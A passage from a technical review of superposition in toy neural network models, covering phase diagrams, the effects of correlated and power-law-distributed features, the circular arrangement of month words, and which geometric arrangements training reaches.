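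### Two features in one dimension

Before the pentagon experiment, Elhage and colleagues mapped two smaller cases, with importance on one axis and density on the other. In the first, two features share one dimension. The first feature has importance 1, the "extra" feature has an importance I between 0.1 and 10, and both have the same density p, between 0.01 and 1. At each point, they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They compared the result with a calculation for three candidate solutions: W = [1, 0], which drops the extra feature; W = [0, 1], which drops the first; and the antipodal W = [1, −1].

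With each error weighted by its importance, the losses worked out earlier become I(p/3 − p²/4) for dropping the extra feature, p/3 − p²/4 for dropping the first and (1 + I)p²/6 for the antipodal pair. Comparing the three gives the boundaries:

| Importance of the extra feature | Antipodal pair is best below density | Best solution above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | First feature only |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | First feature only |
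| 1 | 0.57 | Either feature alone |
| 3 | 0.36 | Extra feature only |
| 10 | 0.16 | Extra feature only |

Sharing a dimension is most useful when the two features are equally important. If they aren't, the antipodal pair adds interference to the more important feature in order to represent the less important one, so the data must be sparser before sharing is worthwhile.

The same formula explains why, in the experiment with 20 features of decreasing importance, superposition began among the less important features and reached the most important ones only as the data became sparser. Each feature had 0.7 times the importance of the one before it. Pairing the sixth feature, which the dense model drops, with the fifth helps once the density is below about 0.51, but pairing it with the first helps only below about 0.24.

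Elhage and colleagues found the same three regions in the trained models and in the calculation, with sharp boundaries between them, though the trained diagram was blurred near the point where the three regions meet. They use "phase change" loosely, for any discontinuous change, rather than in the strict physics sense, which involves a limit of infinite size. In Kshitij Sachan's replication, other activation functions produced quite different diagrams.

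### McGrath's exact solution

Tom McGrath's exact calculation for this case, which leaves out the biases, covers every pair of weights, not just the three candidates. McGrath treated the chance that an input is zero as a spike in the probability distribution, and replaced the ReLU by integrating only over the inputs that make its argument positive. The result can be used to plot the whole loss surface and find its minima.

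The minima are often close to the three candidates but not equal to them. At I = 0.1 and p = 0.175, close to the boundary, the weights [1, −0.8] have a loss about 6 per cent below that of [1, −1], whose loss is slightly lower than that of [1, 0]. This minimum moves smoothly as sparsity changes, which is how McGrath explains the blurred part of the trained diagram. Unequal weights also give unequal dimensionalities, here about 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 1/2 each. The effect is confined to the region near the boundary. At p = 0.05, with I still 0.1, the best weights are close to [1, −0.97] and the dimensionalities are about 0.52 and 0.48.

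The original phase diagram omits the dense minimum described earlier, where both weights are near 1/√2. In this phase, the model stores only the sum of the two features, and McGrath called such features "confused". Elhage and colleagues replied that they had thought this could happen only with correlated features.

This happens because the model has no biases. If both weights are positive, the ReLU has no effect and the model is linear. Without a bias, a linear model has to use its one dimension for the direction in which the raw values are largest. Both features are positive on average, so that direction is their sum. For equal importance, the resulting loss is p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the p/3 from storing one feature and outputting zero for the other. But if a bias can supply the other feature's average, storing one feature also gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, and the confused solution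 loses its advantage. Many directions then have the same loss at I = 1, as in the dense model with 400 features.

Above a density of about 0.58, the confused solution has lower loss than the best antipodal pair of equal-length vectors. This transition appears to be a jump, because the two solutions are far apart. McGrath also found settings with two separate minima, where far fewer starting points can lead to the better minimum than to the worse one.

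### Three features in two dimensions

In the second diagram, two ordinary features of importance 1 and an extra feature of importance I share a plane. Three features in two dimensions leave one direction of input space unrepresented, and Elhage and colleagues named each candidate by the direction it loses. With the same assumptions as before, the expected losses are:

| Direction lost | Arrangement | Expected loss |
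|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1] | Extra feature dropped | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| [1, 0, 0] | One ordinary feature dropped | p/3 − p²/4 |
| [0, 1, 1] | Extra feature paired with an ordinary one | (1 + I)p²/6 |
| [1, 1, 0] | Ordinary features paired, extra feature alone | p²/3 |

An extra feature with I above 1 gets a dimension to itself at every density. In dense data the model drops one of the ordinary features, and below p = 4/7 it pairs the ordinary features instead. In the first diagram, by contrast, even a very important feature had to share the only dimension when the data were sparse enough. An extra feature with I below 1 is either dropped or paired, and the boundary between these outcomes is the same curve as for two features.

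Each loss in the table varies smoothly with I and p. The jumps come from choosing the arrangement with the lowest loss, which changes completely where two of the losses cross. At I = 1 and low density, for instance, the extra feature goes from being half of a pair to having a dimension of its own.

The calculation leaves out the triangle, the arrangement that loses the direction [1, 1, 1]. Under these assumptions, for equal features, the triangle does worse than a pair with a lone feature, as shown earlier. But triangles did appear in the larger models, so the four candidates are incomplete. Elhage and colleagues called this picture preliminary.

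### Frequencies that follow a power law

In language, a few words are very common and most are rare. The frequency of the i-th most common word roughly follows a power law, proportional to 1/i^α with α near 1. We can learn little about such data by changing one feature out of five. Guo and colleagues trained toy models with 10,000 independent features whose densities follow a power law, and kept the average number of active features fixed.

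For exponents up to about 1, the features still split into a stored and a dropped group, as they do when all are equally frequent. As the model widens, features enter the stored group roughly in order of decreasing frequency. Each feature's vector jumps from nearly zero to a substantial length, but the share of stored features rises continuously to 100 per cent. Within the stored group, more frequent features have shorter vectors, less negative biases and a larger share of the hidden space.

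Guo and colleagues measure this share with the leverage score, the upper limit on D_i. At an exponent of 0.2, the scores scatter around the average m/n and rise with frequency, and they report no clustering at particular fractions. A calculation that assumes small differences in frequency predicted the direction of all three trends but overestimated their size. This is unsurprising because the most frequent features were about five times as common as the average.

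With steeper power laws, even the division into two groups becomes less clear. At an exponent of 2, feature lengths in narrow models vary continuously from the most to the least frequent feature, with no boundary between stored and dropped features.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* reports the opposite trend in lengths. In its models with strong superposition, the most frequent features have vectors longer than 1 and the rare ones have vectors shorter than 1. The two results need not conflict, because these models were trained with an extra term that pulls every length towards 1, whereas Guo and colleagues describe training on the reconstruction error alone. There are about m²/2 long vectors, close to the largest possible size of an equiangular tight frame, and their average squared overlap is close to the Welch bound. The rare features have larger overlaps. This combination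 of well-spaced frequent features and crowded rare ones has no obvious counterpart among the small shapes.

Prieto and colleagues tested a model with 800 hidden dimensions trained on word occurrences in real text. They classified the 522 most frequent words as stored in linear superposition, where a readout can use interference. They classified another 4,073 as relying on the ReLU to filter interference out. Words also co-occur, so frequency alone may not explain the split.

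Ivanov and colleagues cover features with different sparsities only in a short appendix. For models with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions and sparsities from 0.1 to 0.9, they report the same linear relation between dimensionality and squared length as in the uniform case. This suggests that features still settle into separate eigenspaces of the frame operator. Their dimensionalities need not be the familiar fractions, however, because vectors in a tight frame can have different lengths and therefore different dimensionalities.

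### Deformation and jumps

Elhage and colleagues concluded from the pentagon example that non-uniform superposition can, "at least in some cases", be understood as deformations of the uniform shapes and jumps between them. They said they were far from a comprehensive theory.

The claim is well supported for five features in a plane. Chen and colleagues proved that the regular pentagon is, up to rotation, a non-degenerate critical point of the one-active loss. By a standard result of calculus, any sufficiently small change in the densities or importances therefore moves the pentagon slightly without destroying it. The evidence for the jump to two pairs is the observed crossing of the loss curves. McGrath's solution also supports the claim for two features in one dimension, but adds a phase that is not a deformation of the antipodal pair. For three features in two dimensions, the evidence is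 agreement between trained models and four hand-picked candidates.

Unequal features should deform shapes without positive overlaps the least. Antipodal pairs, triangles and tetrahedra reproduce a single active feature exactly, whatever the importances and densities, so unequal features can distort them only through inputs with several active features. Pentagons and square antiprisms have positive overlaps, and the loss from these overlaps depends on the densities even when only one feature is active at a time. In a sparse model with moderately unequal features, the cluster at 1/2 should therefore stay fairly tight while those at 2/5 and 3/8 spread into bands. The experiments with one altered feature are consistent with this prediction but do not test it.

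The claim remains a conjecture for thousands of features with widely different frequencies, and the power-law results give it little support. Guo and colleagues could explain much of what they saw without any small shapes, as with uniform features. Their models were also wide, with many features active at once, so the results don't show what unequal features do in the narrow, sparse setting where the shapes first appeared.

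## Features that occur together

Real features are rarely independent, though unequal features can be. Features are independent when knowing that one is active gives no information about the others. A picture that contains fur, for example, probably also contains ears, so these two features are not independent.

### Correlated and anticorrelated sets

Elhage and colleagues built two kinds of dependence into their artificial data:

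- In a correlated feature set, one random draw decides whether all the features are zero or all are active. The values of the active features remain independent.
- In an anticorrelated feature set, at most one feature is active at a time. With probability S the whole set is zero. Otherwise one member, chosen at random, gets a value between 0 and 1 and the rest stay at zero.

They then trained small models with two hidden dimensions, where the arrangement is visible on a plane:

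| Features | Arrangement after training |
|---|---|
| Two correlated pairs | The members of each pair are at right angles |
| Two anticorrelated pairs | The members of each pair point in opposite directions |
| Three correlated pairs | The six features form a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side |

In these and similar runs, correlated features take perpendicular directions if there is room. With less room, they lie as close together as possible, and with even less, they merge into one direction. When anticorrelated features have to share a direction, they preferably take opposite signs.

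The loss for two features in one dimension accounts for most of this order. Let each feature be active with probability p, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Code | Independent | Always active together | Never active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | p²/3 | p/3 | 0 |
| Both features on the same vector | p/3 − p²/4 | p/12 | p/3 |
| One stored, the other answered with its average | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 − p²/4 |

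An antipodal pair reproduces anticorrelated features perfectly because they are never active together, but it is the worst of the three codes for correlated features, which are always active together.

The vectors of four features in a plane form a square whether the pairs are correlated or anticorrelated. The correlations determine which feature sits at which corner. If opposite corners hold features from different correlated sets, the expected loss is 2p²/3, where p is the feature density. If they hold features from the same set, the loss is 2p/3, which is twenty times as large at p = 0.05.

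### The hexagon and merged pairs

Three correlated pairs of features cannot fit in a plane with the two features of every pair perpendicular unless different pairs overlap heavily. The hexagon is a compromise that puts the features of each pair at adjacent corners, where each contributes to the other's estimate. Suppose the vectors have squared length 2/3, the biases are zero, and one pair is active with values a and b. The first feature's readout is 2a/3 + b/3, and each member of the pair has an error of size |a − b|/3. One corner next to the pair also receives a false signal of size |a − b|/3, so the squared errors add up to (a − b)²/3.

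If the two vectors merge, both readouts become (a + b)/2 and the squared errors add up to (a − b)²/2. The hexagon is therefore better when only one pair is active at a time. Elhage and colleagues note that six independent features would not form such a hexagon, although the loss calculated earlier for one active feature is lower for the hexagon than for a pentagon that leaves one feature out.

As the data became denser, the pairs merged one after another:

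| Activation density | Merged pairs |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.05 | None |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three |
| Above 0.5 | The solution matches principal component analysis |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. For a correlated pair of features a and b, the main direction is (a + b)/√2, and a model that merges the pair keeps this sum and loses the difference (a − b)/√2. Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition trade off, with correlation favouring PCA and sparsity favouring superposition. Some of their sparse models also merged a pair, but they attributed those merges to a failure of training.

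### Local orthogonal bases

A larger model had 20 features in ten dimensions, divided into two correlated sets of ten. The model as a whole was in superposition, but after training the ten vectors within each set were nearly perpendicular, so each set spanned the hidden space with little interference between its features. Elhage and colleagues call this a local almost-orthogonal basis.

If the vectors within each set were exactly perpendicular, the arrangement would be Nanda's two rotated sets, which without positive overlaps must be ten antipodal pairs. Pairing features across the two sets then costs 10p²/3, exactly what ten antipodal pairs of independent features would cost. The correlation does no harm because it never makes opposite features active together more often than chance. (In three dimensions, two correlated sets of three can end up as an octahedron built in this way.)

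If real networks do the same, a researcher could restrict the inputs to one topic and treat the features active there as nearly perpendicular. PCA, which superposition normally makes unreliable, could then be a reasonable tool. In Huang and Hahn's experiment, by contrast, features that never occurred together overlapped inside a shared subspace.

### Ten thousand words

Sets of features that are always or never active together only crudely imitate real data. Prieto and colleagues kept the toy model but replaced its input with text, in a setting they call Bag-of-Words Superposition. The features are the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common function words. Each input represents 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and each entry is 1 if the corresponding word appears in them and 0 otherwise. This gave about 1.6 million training inputs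 in which the features are known but their correlations come from human writing.

In such data, interference can be constructive, meaning that it moves a readout towards the right value. The simplest case is the linear model, whose best Gram matrix WᵀW is the projection P onto the m main components of the data. If x_i is the centred value of feature i and ε_i its reconstruction error, the interference it receives is

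(1 − ‖W_i‖²) x_i − ε_i

When the data lie within m dimensions, ε_i is zero and the interference is proportional to the feature itself. Suppose 12 features always vary together as points around a circle, so their values lie in a plane. The 12 squared lengths add up to 2, so each is 1/6. Each feature then contributes 1/6 of its own readout, and the other 11 contribute the remaining 5/6.

Real text only approximates this condition, so some harmful interference remains. The ReLU and a negative bias can remove much of it, and the two mechanisms can act on the same feature.

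Weight decay, the penalty on squared lengths, favours the projection. A network that filters interference with the ReLU needs vectors of length about 1, so its squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features it stores, or n if it stores all of them. For a projection the sum is m. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the first sum can be up to 50 times the second. The projection's sum is also m when the features are independent, but it then captures very little of their variance, only 2 per cent with 200 dimensions if the variances are equal. A network can have both small weights and good reconstruction only when the features are strongly correlated.

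### From a circle to antipodal pairs

To see which of the two mechanisms a model uses, Prieto and colleagues made a dataset of 12 artificial "months". For each input they picked a month, added a little noise to its position on the circle, and made each feature active with a probability that was high for features near that position and low for those on the opposite side. They trained one linear model and one ReLU model at each hidden width.

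The linear model placed the 12 features according to the principal components at every width. The ReLU model did the same below six dimensions, arranging the features in a circle. From six to ten dimensions it arranged them in antipodal pairs, and at 12 it gave each feature its own dimension.

The covariance of the data shows why. With the default settings, ignoring the blur, about four features are active in a typical input. Two opposite months are both active in about 0.5 per cent of inputs, compared with 13 per cent if they were independent. The table compares the expected squared error of the best linear projection with that of antipodal pairs of opposite months, where the model answers with the average for any feature that doesn't fit:

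| Hidden dimensions | Linear projection | Antipodal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

Two dimensions have room for only four features in antipodal pairs, whereas projecting all 12 month features onto the circle captures about 65 per cent of their variance. Six dimensions have room for all 12 in pairs, and the pairs perform much better than the circle there. Correlation between the features helps both arrangements, because it concentrates the variance in a plane and makes opposite months ideal antipodal partners.

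The team repeated the test with features arranged on a figure of eight and on a sphere. In both cases, the linear and ReLU models had similar overlaps at two and three dimensions, but the overlaps diverged at larger widths.

### Months, Christmas and the Beatles

In the WikiText data, January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the correlations between months follow the calendar's cycle. PCA on the data columns for the 12 months therefore gives a circle, as does PCA on the vectors for the months in a ReLU model with 1,000 hidden dimensions. No two of those vectors were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with 98 per cent of their variance explained. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition.

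Seasonal words lie near the months they accompany. When "Christmas" appears alone, the model returns only about 0.2 for it instead of 1. Words such as "December" supply much of the rest when they appear with it. If all 12 months appear without "Christmas", their contributions nearly cancel, so the model doesn't wrongly output "Christmas".

The reconstruction of "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members depends even more on context. The model hardly reconstructs these words when they appear alone, but it explains more than half of their variance on ordinary validation texts. Interference improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the texts containing "Beatles". When related words appeared without "Beatles", the bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

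Words with related meanings also formed clusters. With 200 hidden dimensions, verbs, proper names and sports terms separated clearly on a two-dimensional map of the word vectors. At 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but weight decay restored them. The evidence for clusters is less exact than that for the circle, because it rests on maps that distort distances and on word categories that an AI model proposed and the team corrected by hand. Even words that the model reconstructed poorly fell into sensible clusters, so a word's place in a cluster doesn't show that the network has stored it well.

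### Why co-occurrence gives a circle

The essay *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the circular ordering of days and months in language models needs a separate explanation. Packing many sparse features into few dimensions does not explain why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, though similar vectors for related words would not be surprising.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the order from word counts. They study word embeddings, vectors that a simple model learns from how often words appear near each other. The argument for the months runs as follows:

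1. Suppose the tendency of two months to occur together depends only on the time between them. In the 12-by-12 table of these tendencies, each row is then the previous row shifted by one place.
2. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves around the year, and each frequency except the very lowest and highest comes as a cosine and a sine with the same eigenvalue.
3. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with time, the wave that completes one cycle a year has the largest eigenvalue. Its cosine and sine become the two main coordinates of the embeddings, and these place the months on a circle in calendar order.

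The faster waves add ripples in other dimensions. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, found that the first assumption holds well for the months. A table that depends only on the time between them explains 87 per cent of the variation in a Wikipedia sample. They also extend the theory to other symmetries. In 371 chorales by Bach, chord statistics change little under transposition and inversion, and the predicted arrangement of the 24 major and minor chords matched the learned one with an average cosine of 0.98.

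The months don't need to occur together to form a circle. Karkada and colleagues erased every month-to-month entry from the co-occurrence statistics of 25,000 words and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months, without the ambiguous "May", still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, and their links to the months were enough to restore the circle. This theory covers embeddings without a ReLU, so it explains the part of the toy model's behaviour that resembles PCA but not the antipodal pairs.

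### How far correlation fixes the arrangement

If co-occurrence determines where features go, models trained from different random starts should arrange their features more similarly as correlations grow stronger. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using a small classifier with two linear layers and no ReLU. Each class has its own inputs, which count as evidence for it. The network compresses all the inputs into m dimensions and must then identify the class with the largest total.

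The team trained ten models under each of three conditions: independent inputs, inputs linked in pairs that activate together, and inputs with a global correlation like that of the months, where classes with neighbouring numbers often occur together. They listed the cosines between every two class vectors in each model and calculated the correlation between the lists of every two models. A correlation of 1 means that the same classes have the same relations in both models.

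| Classes | Dimensions | Independent | Paired | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Paired correlations made the two members of a pair perpendicular but constrained nothing else. Global correlation fixed the order of the classes, and the models became nearly identical up to rotation.

Models trained on independent inputs could form the same regular hexagon in every run and still score close to zero, because the measure compares named classes, and six classes can be arranged around a hexagon in 60 different orders. The low values therefore don't show that the shape varies between runs. As with the 2022 square, correlation can determine which feature is at which corner without changing the shape.

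Stevinson and colleagues found similar agreement in image classifiers with a narrow last layer. The overlaps between classes correlated at 0.80 or more across runs, and "cat" lay near "dog". Each image has only one class, so they attribute the pattern to which classes the network tends to confuse. In support of this, a network pretrained on millions of other images made almost no mistakes on its ten classes, and its class vectors were evenly spaced in a random order, as in neural collapse.

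### Repulsion and co-occurrence in one model

Energies in which vectors repel each other, such as Thomson's, explain the polytopes formed by independent features. They can't explain a circle of 12 months, where neighbours are only 30 degrees apart, because vectors that repel each other would spread into the other available dimensions. Co-occurrence can't explain the pentagon of five independent features, because they are uncorrelated. Both explanations start from the same reconstruction error, but they differ in whether a positive overlap mostly produces false signals or mostly correct ones.

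The 12-month experiment is the clearest evidence that one kind of model can do both, because only the width changed. The results for text show both mechanisms in a single network. In the 800-dimensional model described earlier, some words were linearly recoverable and 4,073 depended on the ReLU. Antipodal pairs alone could not store those 4,073 words, because 800 dimensions can hold at most 1,600 vectors without a positive overlap.

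The balance also varies between groups of words. As the hidden layer widened, the month vectors became nearly perpendicular and no longer formed a circle, while the first ten Roman numerals stayed in order. Prieto and colleagues give no general rule for predicting which mechanism will dominate. Their autoencoders also use the same weights to store and read features, which ties the geometry of the vectors more closely to the data than separate weights might.

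A circular arrangement of features does not by itself prove that they occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, with every pair of numbers appearing only once, so the data contained no correlations. Circles formed anyway because the network computes with the sines and cosines of angles. Accuracy was 94 per cent when the team kept only the directions that encode these values, and 3 per cent when they removed those directions.

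## Which shape training reaches

Training may seldom find the arrangement with the lowest loss. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each meant to lower the loss slightly. It can settle on an arrangement that no small change improves, even if a very different one would be better.

A critical point is a setting of the weights and biases where the loss has zero slope in every direction. It is a local minimum if no small change lowers the loss, and a saddle if some small change does. Training slows down near a saddle and then moves away from it, but it can stay at a local minimum indefinitely.

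The cube is a saddle point of the energy, at least for unit vectors without biases. Turning its upper square by a small angle φ (in radians) lowers the sum of each corner's squared positive overlaps from 0.333 to about 0.333 − 0.22φ². The energy falls equally in both directions, so its slope is zero at φ = 0. It keeps falling until the square has turned 45 degrees and the cube has become an antiprism. A training run that came close to a cube would probably twist out of it, which fits the absence of cubes from the trained models.

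### Regular polygons as critical points

Chen and colleagues give the most exact account of the critical points for features in a plane. They derive a closed formula for the loss when one feature is active, averaged over the features, by integrating over the feature values for which each ReLU's input is positive.

When no bias is positive, the whole loss is

L = (1/3n) Σ_i H_i

H_i = Σ_j (g_ij + b_i)³/g_ij + (1−s_i)² − 3(1−s_i)b_i + 3b_i² + b_i³/s_i + b_i³/s_i²

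Here g_ij is the inner product W_i·W_j, s_i is the squared length of W_i, and the sum over j includes only the other features for which g_ij exceeds −b_i. The remaining terms measure how badly the model reproduces feature i itself. If s_i is smaller than −b_i, the output for feature i is always zero, and these terms are replaced by 1.

Regular polygons are natural candidates for critical points because of their symmetry. If all corners have the same length and bias, each corner has the same surroundings on its left and on its right, so turning it slightly either way has the same effect. Only the common length and the common bias are left to determine, which gives two equations in two unknowns. The team solved these numerically for five to eight corners. They treated the square separately, with length 1 and bias 0. This table gives the one-active loss summed over the corners:

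| Corners | Length | Bias | Feature values that come out as zero | One-active loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | None | 0 |
| 5 | 1.170 | −0.282 | Below 0.21 | 0.079 |
| 6 | 1.321 | −0.618 | Below 0.35 | 0.289 |
| 7 | 1.448 | −0.967 | Below 0.46 | 0.583 |
| 8 | 1.550 | −1.291 | Below 0.54 | 0.924 |

With eight features in a plane, the regular octagon is a critical point but not the best shape. A heptagon that leaves one feature out has a lower one-active loss, because dropping a feature adds at most 1/3 to the loss, while an eighth corner adds 0.34.

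For polygons with more than eight corners, Chen and colleagues have only conjectures. They found solutions for every multiple of 4 they checked, up to about 200 corners, and conjecture that these polygons are always critical points. They found no solutions for other numbers of corners up to 203 and conjecture that none exist. Their search assumed that the bias leaves some false signal between any two corners less than 90 degrees apart. Without this assumption, the formula has a critical point with nine corners, at length 1.62 and bias −1.54, where only adjacent corners interfere. The second conjecture can therefore hold only for polygons that satisfy the assumption.

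### Three minima for six features

With six features in a plane, at least three arrangements are local minima:

| Arrangement | Sixth feature | Loss | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Silenced by a negative bias | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Pentagon | Zero vector, output fixed at 1/12 | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | Stored | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

In the first row, the sixth feature's readout is negative for every input. The loss is the same for any sufficiently short feature vector and sufficiently negative bias, so the gradient for both is zero and gradient descent leaves the feature unstored.

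In the second row, the output is the feature's average of 1/12, since the feature is active in one input out of six with a mean value of 1/2. Here the slope of the loss pushes the feature's vector back towards zero. As with a rare fifth feature added to two pairs, a short vector is worse than none. A vector of short length ℓ removes about 0.58ℓ² of the one-active loss, but false signals add about 1.14ℓ². The hexagon is better only once the sixth vector is long and the other five have moved aside, so small downhill steps from the pentagon cannot reach it.

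The last column of the table comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings fit the data equally well. The local learning coefficient measures how precisely the parameters must be set to stay near a given loss. In simple cases, it is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises.

The model has 18 parameters: 12 weights and six biases. Rotating all the vectors together never changes the loss, so at most 17 directions can affect it. For the hexagon, all 17 do, and the coefficient is half that number, 8.5. For the pentagon with a silenced feature, small changes to that feature's two weights and its bias don't affect the loss either, which leaves 14 directions and a coefficient of 7. If the feature's output is instead fixed at 1/12, those three parameters affect the loss again.

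The coefficient also determines how quickly the region of nearly equal loss shrinks. If we halve the tolerated excess loss, the volume of that region falls by a factor of 2⁷ = 128 for the pentagon with a silenced feature and about 362 for the hexagon. Chen and colleagues call the hexagon more complex in this sense.

Counting directions does not give the coefficient for squares, because the curvature of the loss there depends on the direction of approach. The team estimated it by random sampling and got about 5.3 for a square with two silenced features, which has a loss of 0.111.

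### More data favours the hexagon

The coefficient makes a prediction about Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters instead of following a path through them. That probability depends on how well the setting fits N training examples and on a prior, here one that favours small weights. According to the theory, the most probable shape has the smallest value of

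N × loss + coefficient × ln N + constant

As the number of examples N grows, the loss comes to outweigh the coefficient. Chen and colleagues calculated that, at about 600 examples, the hexagon should become more probable than the pentagon with a silenced feature. When they sampled parameters according to their probability, the switch came between 600 and 700 examples.

The agreement is good, but it depends on the constant, which the team estimated from the prior and describes as not well understood. Without the constant, the predicted switch would come at about 445 examples.

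Random sampling also rarely moved between the shapes. With 4,000 examples, most sampling chains started near a pentagon with its sixth output fixed, rarely left it, and almost never reached the hexagon.

### From simple shapes to complex ones

In ordinary training, the loss often stays level for a while and then drops suddenly. Chen and colleagues tested whether these level stretches correspond to their critical points, using six features in a plane. They started one set of runs near a square, with a little random noise, and trained each run on 1,000 examples. They started another 400 runs from randomly sampled parameters, with N = 100. In both sets, the level stretches matched the losses of known critical points.

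In the first example, the network began close to a square with one corner silenced, moved to a complete square and ended at a pentagon. These shapes have losses of about 0.153, 0.104 and 0.069, and the estimated learning coefficient rose at each jump. In other runs, the network gained the square's corners one at a time or moved from one kind of pentagon to the other. No run went from a pentagon to a hexagon. The team says this might still happen with a low probability at each step, and the two pentagon minima explain why it would be rare.

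The team interprets the pattern as a tendency of training to move from simple, high-loss solutions to complex, low-loss ones. They conjecture that every jump seen in training has a Bayesian counterpart, a sample size at which the favored shape changes from the first to the second. Their calculations supported this for most of the observed jumps and were inconclusive for two. The converse does not hold, because the step from pentagon to hexagon appeared in the Bayesian experiment but not in training.

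The evidence for a general tendency is weaker than it looks in the plots. Among the 18 families of critical points that the team lists for six features, those with lower loss almost always have a higher coefficient. Training lowers the loss, so any path through these shapes would raise the coefficient, whatever caused the jumps. The team chose the square as a starting point so that runs would pass through high-loss shapes, yet only about a quarter of 30 runs jumped at all. Neither set of runs began from the small random weights of normal training, so the experiments do not show how often a normal run ends at a hexagon.

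### Jumps between dimensionalities

Elhage and colleagues saw similar jumps in larger models with many equally important features. In one model, where every stored feature ended in an antipodal pair, they plotted the dimensionality of each feature during training. Some features jumped from one value to another and swapped places instead of drifting to their final values. The loss fell at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second.

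They suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many such jumps. This is plausible because each step can be small. In the example of 400 features in 30 dimensions, storing one more feature without positive interference lowers the one-active loss by only about 0.3 per cent. A few dozen such steps at different times would look like a smooth curve. However, the paper's evidence comes from one model, and they describe this part of their work as a brief detour.

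### The path to the octahedron

With three hidden dimensions, we can plot the feature vectors as points in space and follow them through training. Elhage and colleagues did this for six features in two correlated sets of three. Training went through distinct stages. Each stage was visible in the loss curve and corresponded to a simple geometric change.

The network first learned the linear solution that principal component analysis would give, and only later a better one that uses the ReLU. When the features are sparse, the sum of the three features in each set has about ten times the variance of any direction that measures differences between them. Learning the two sums therefore brings the largest early improvement, and the network separates the features within each set afterwards.

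The final shape was an octahedron in which opposite corners belong to different sets. It is also a triangular antiprism, with each set forming one of the two triangles.

The octahedron seemed to attract the network strongly, but runs reached it by different routes. Some went straight into an antiprism, while others first arranged their features in opposite pairs. The team presumes that the route depends on which arrangement was closest when the previous stage ended. In the plane, by contrast, different starting points can leave the network in permanently different shapes.

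### Symmetry and stability

Ivanov and colleagues extended the symmetry argument beyond polygons in 2026. They study gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and follow the Gram matrix M = WᵀW instead of the weights:

dM/dt = −(MΦ + ΦM)

The matrix Φ describes how the loss changes with each entry of M. If swapping features leaves both the arrangement and the loss unchanged, Φ has the same symmetry, and so does the arrangement at every later time. For highly symmetric tight frames of equally sparse features, the eigenspaces of M therefore stop changing, though the lengths of the vectors can still change.

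Ivanov and colleagues call this result "stability", but they prove only that a perfectly symmetric arrangement stays symmetric, not that a slightly disturbed one returns to its shape. The theorem applies to the cube, which is a symmetric tight frame, yet a slight twist lowers the cube's energy, so it is not stable in the stronger sense. Random starting weights are never exactly symmetric, so training depends on how arrangements behave after small disturbances. Ivanov and colleagues only hypothesise stability under gradient descent. For five to eight features in a plane, Chen and colleagues did show, by calculating second derivatives, that the regular polygons are stable when one feature is active at a time.

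### Choosing the run with the lowest loss

Attempts to repeat these experiments will probably include some failed runs. Models with two hidden dimensions are the easiest to draw, but Elhage and colleagues warn that they are much harder to optimise than models with even three. For this reason, they kept only the best of several fits for the perturbed pentagon.

They went further with a different model, which also has a ReLU on its hidden layer. For ten features and five hidden neurons, they trained 1,000 models at each sparsity and showed the best. They report that typical solutions were often similar, but the best ones revealed more structure.

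Keeping only the run with the lowest loss is sound if the aim is to find the best arrangement. Its loss is an upper limit on the true minimum, and more runs can tighten that limit. But the best run may differ from what one run usually produces. If one run in a hundred reaches the lowest-loss shape, the best of 1,000 runs will almost certainly have it, while the best of ten will have it about one time in ten. Selection can also make shapes look more regular than they usually are, because distorted versions have a higher loss and get discarded. The boundaries in a diagram made this way show where the best shape changes, but the shape that typical runs reach may change elsewhere or more gradually.

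The rejected runs are also evidence of which shape training reaches, as the crossing loss curves in the pentagon experiment showed. The two-feature phase diagram averages nine out of ten runs, so it better reflects typical training.

Selection is less of a worry for the clustered fractions in the model with 400 features, because each trained model contains many separate groups and choosing between whole models cannot fix individual groups. If each of fifteen pentagons had an independent 80 per cent chance of forming properly, all fifteen would do so in fewer than 4 per cent of models. Tight clusters therefore suggest that most groups reach their shape in a single run.

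## Conditions under which the small shapes dissolve

The tight clusters of dimensionalities come from one kind of model, with 30 hidden dimensions and 400 interchangeable features. Other sizes, densities and activation functions can blur or replace the small shapes.

### Competition and training time

In a note on "pressure" published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Henighan and Olah linked cleaner shapes to more competing features and longer training. The note is short and contains no measurements, so it is weak evidence, but the geometry may explain why competition would have this effect.

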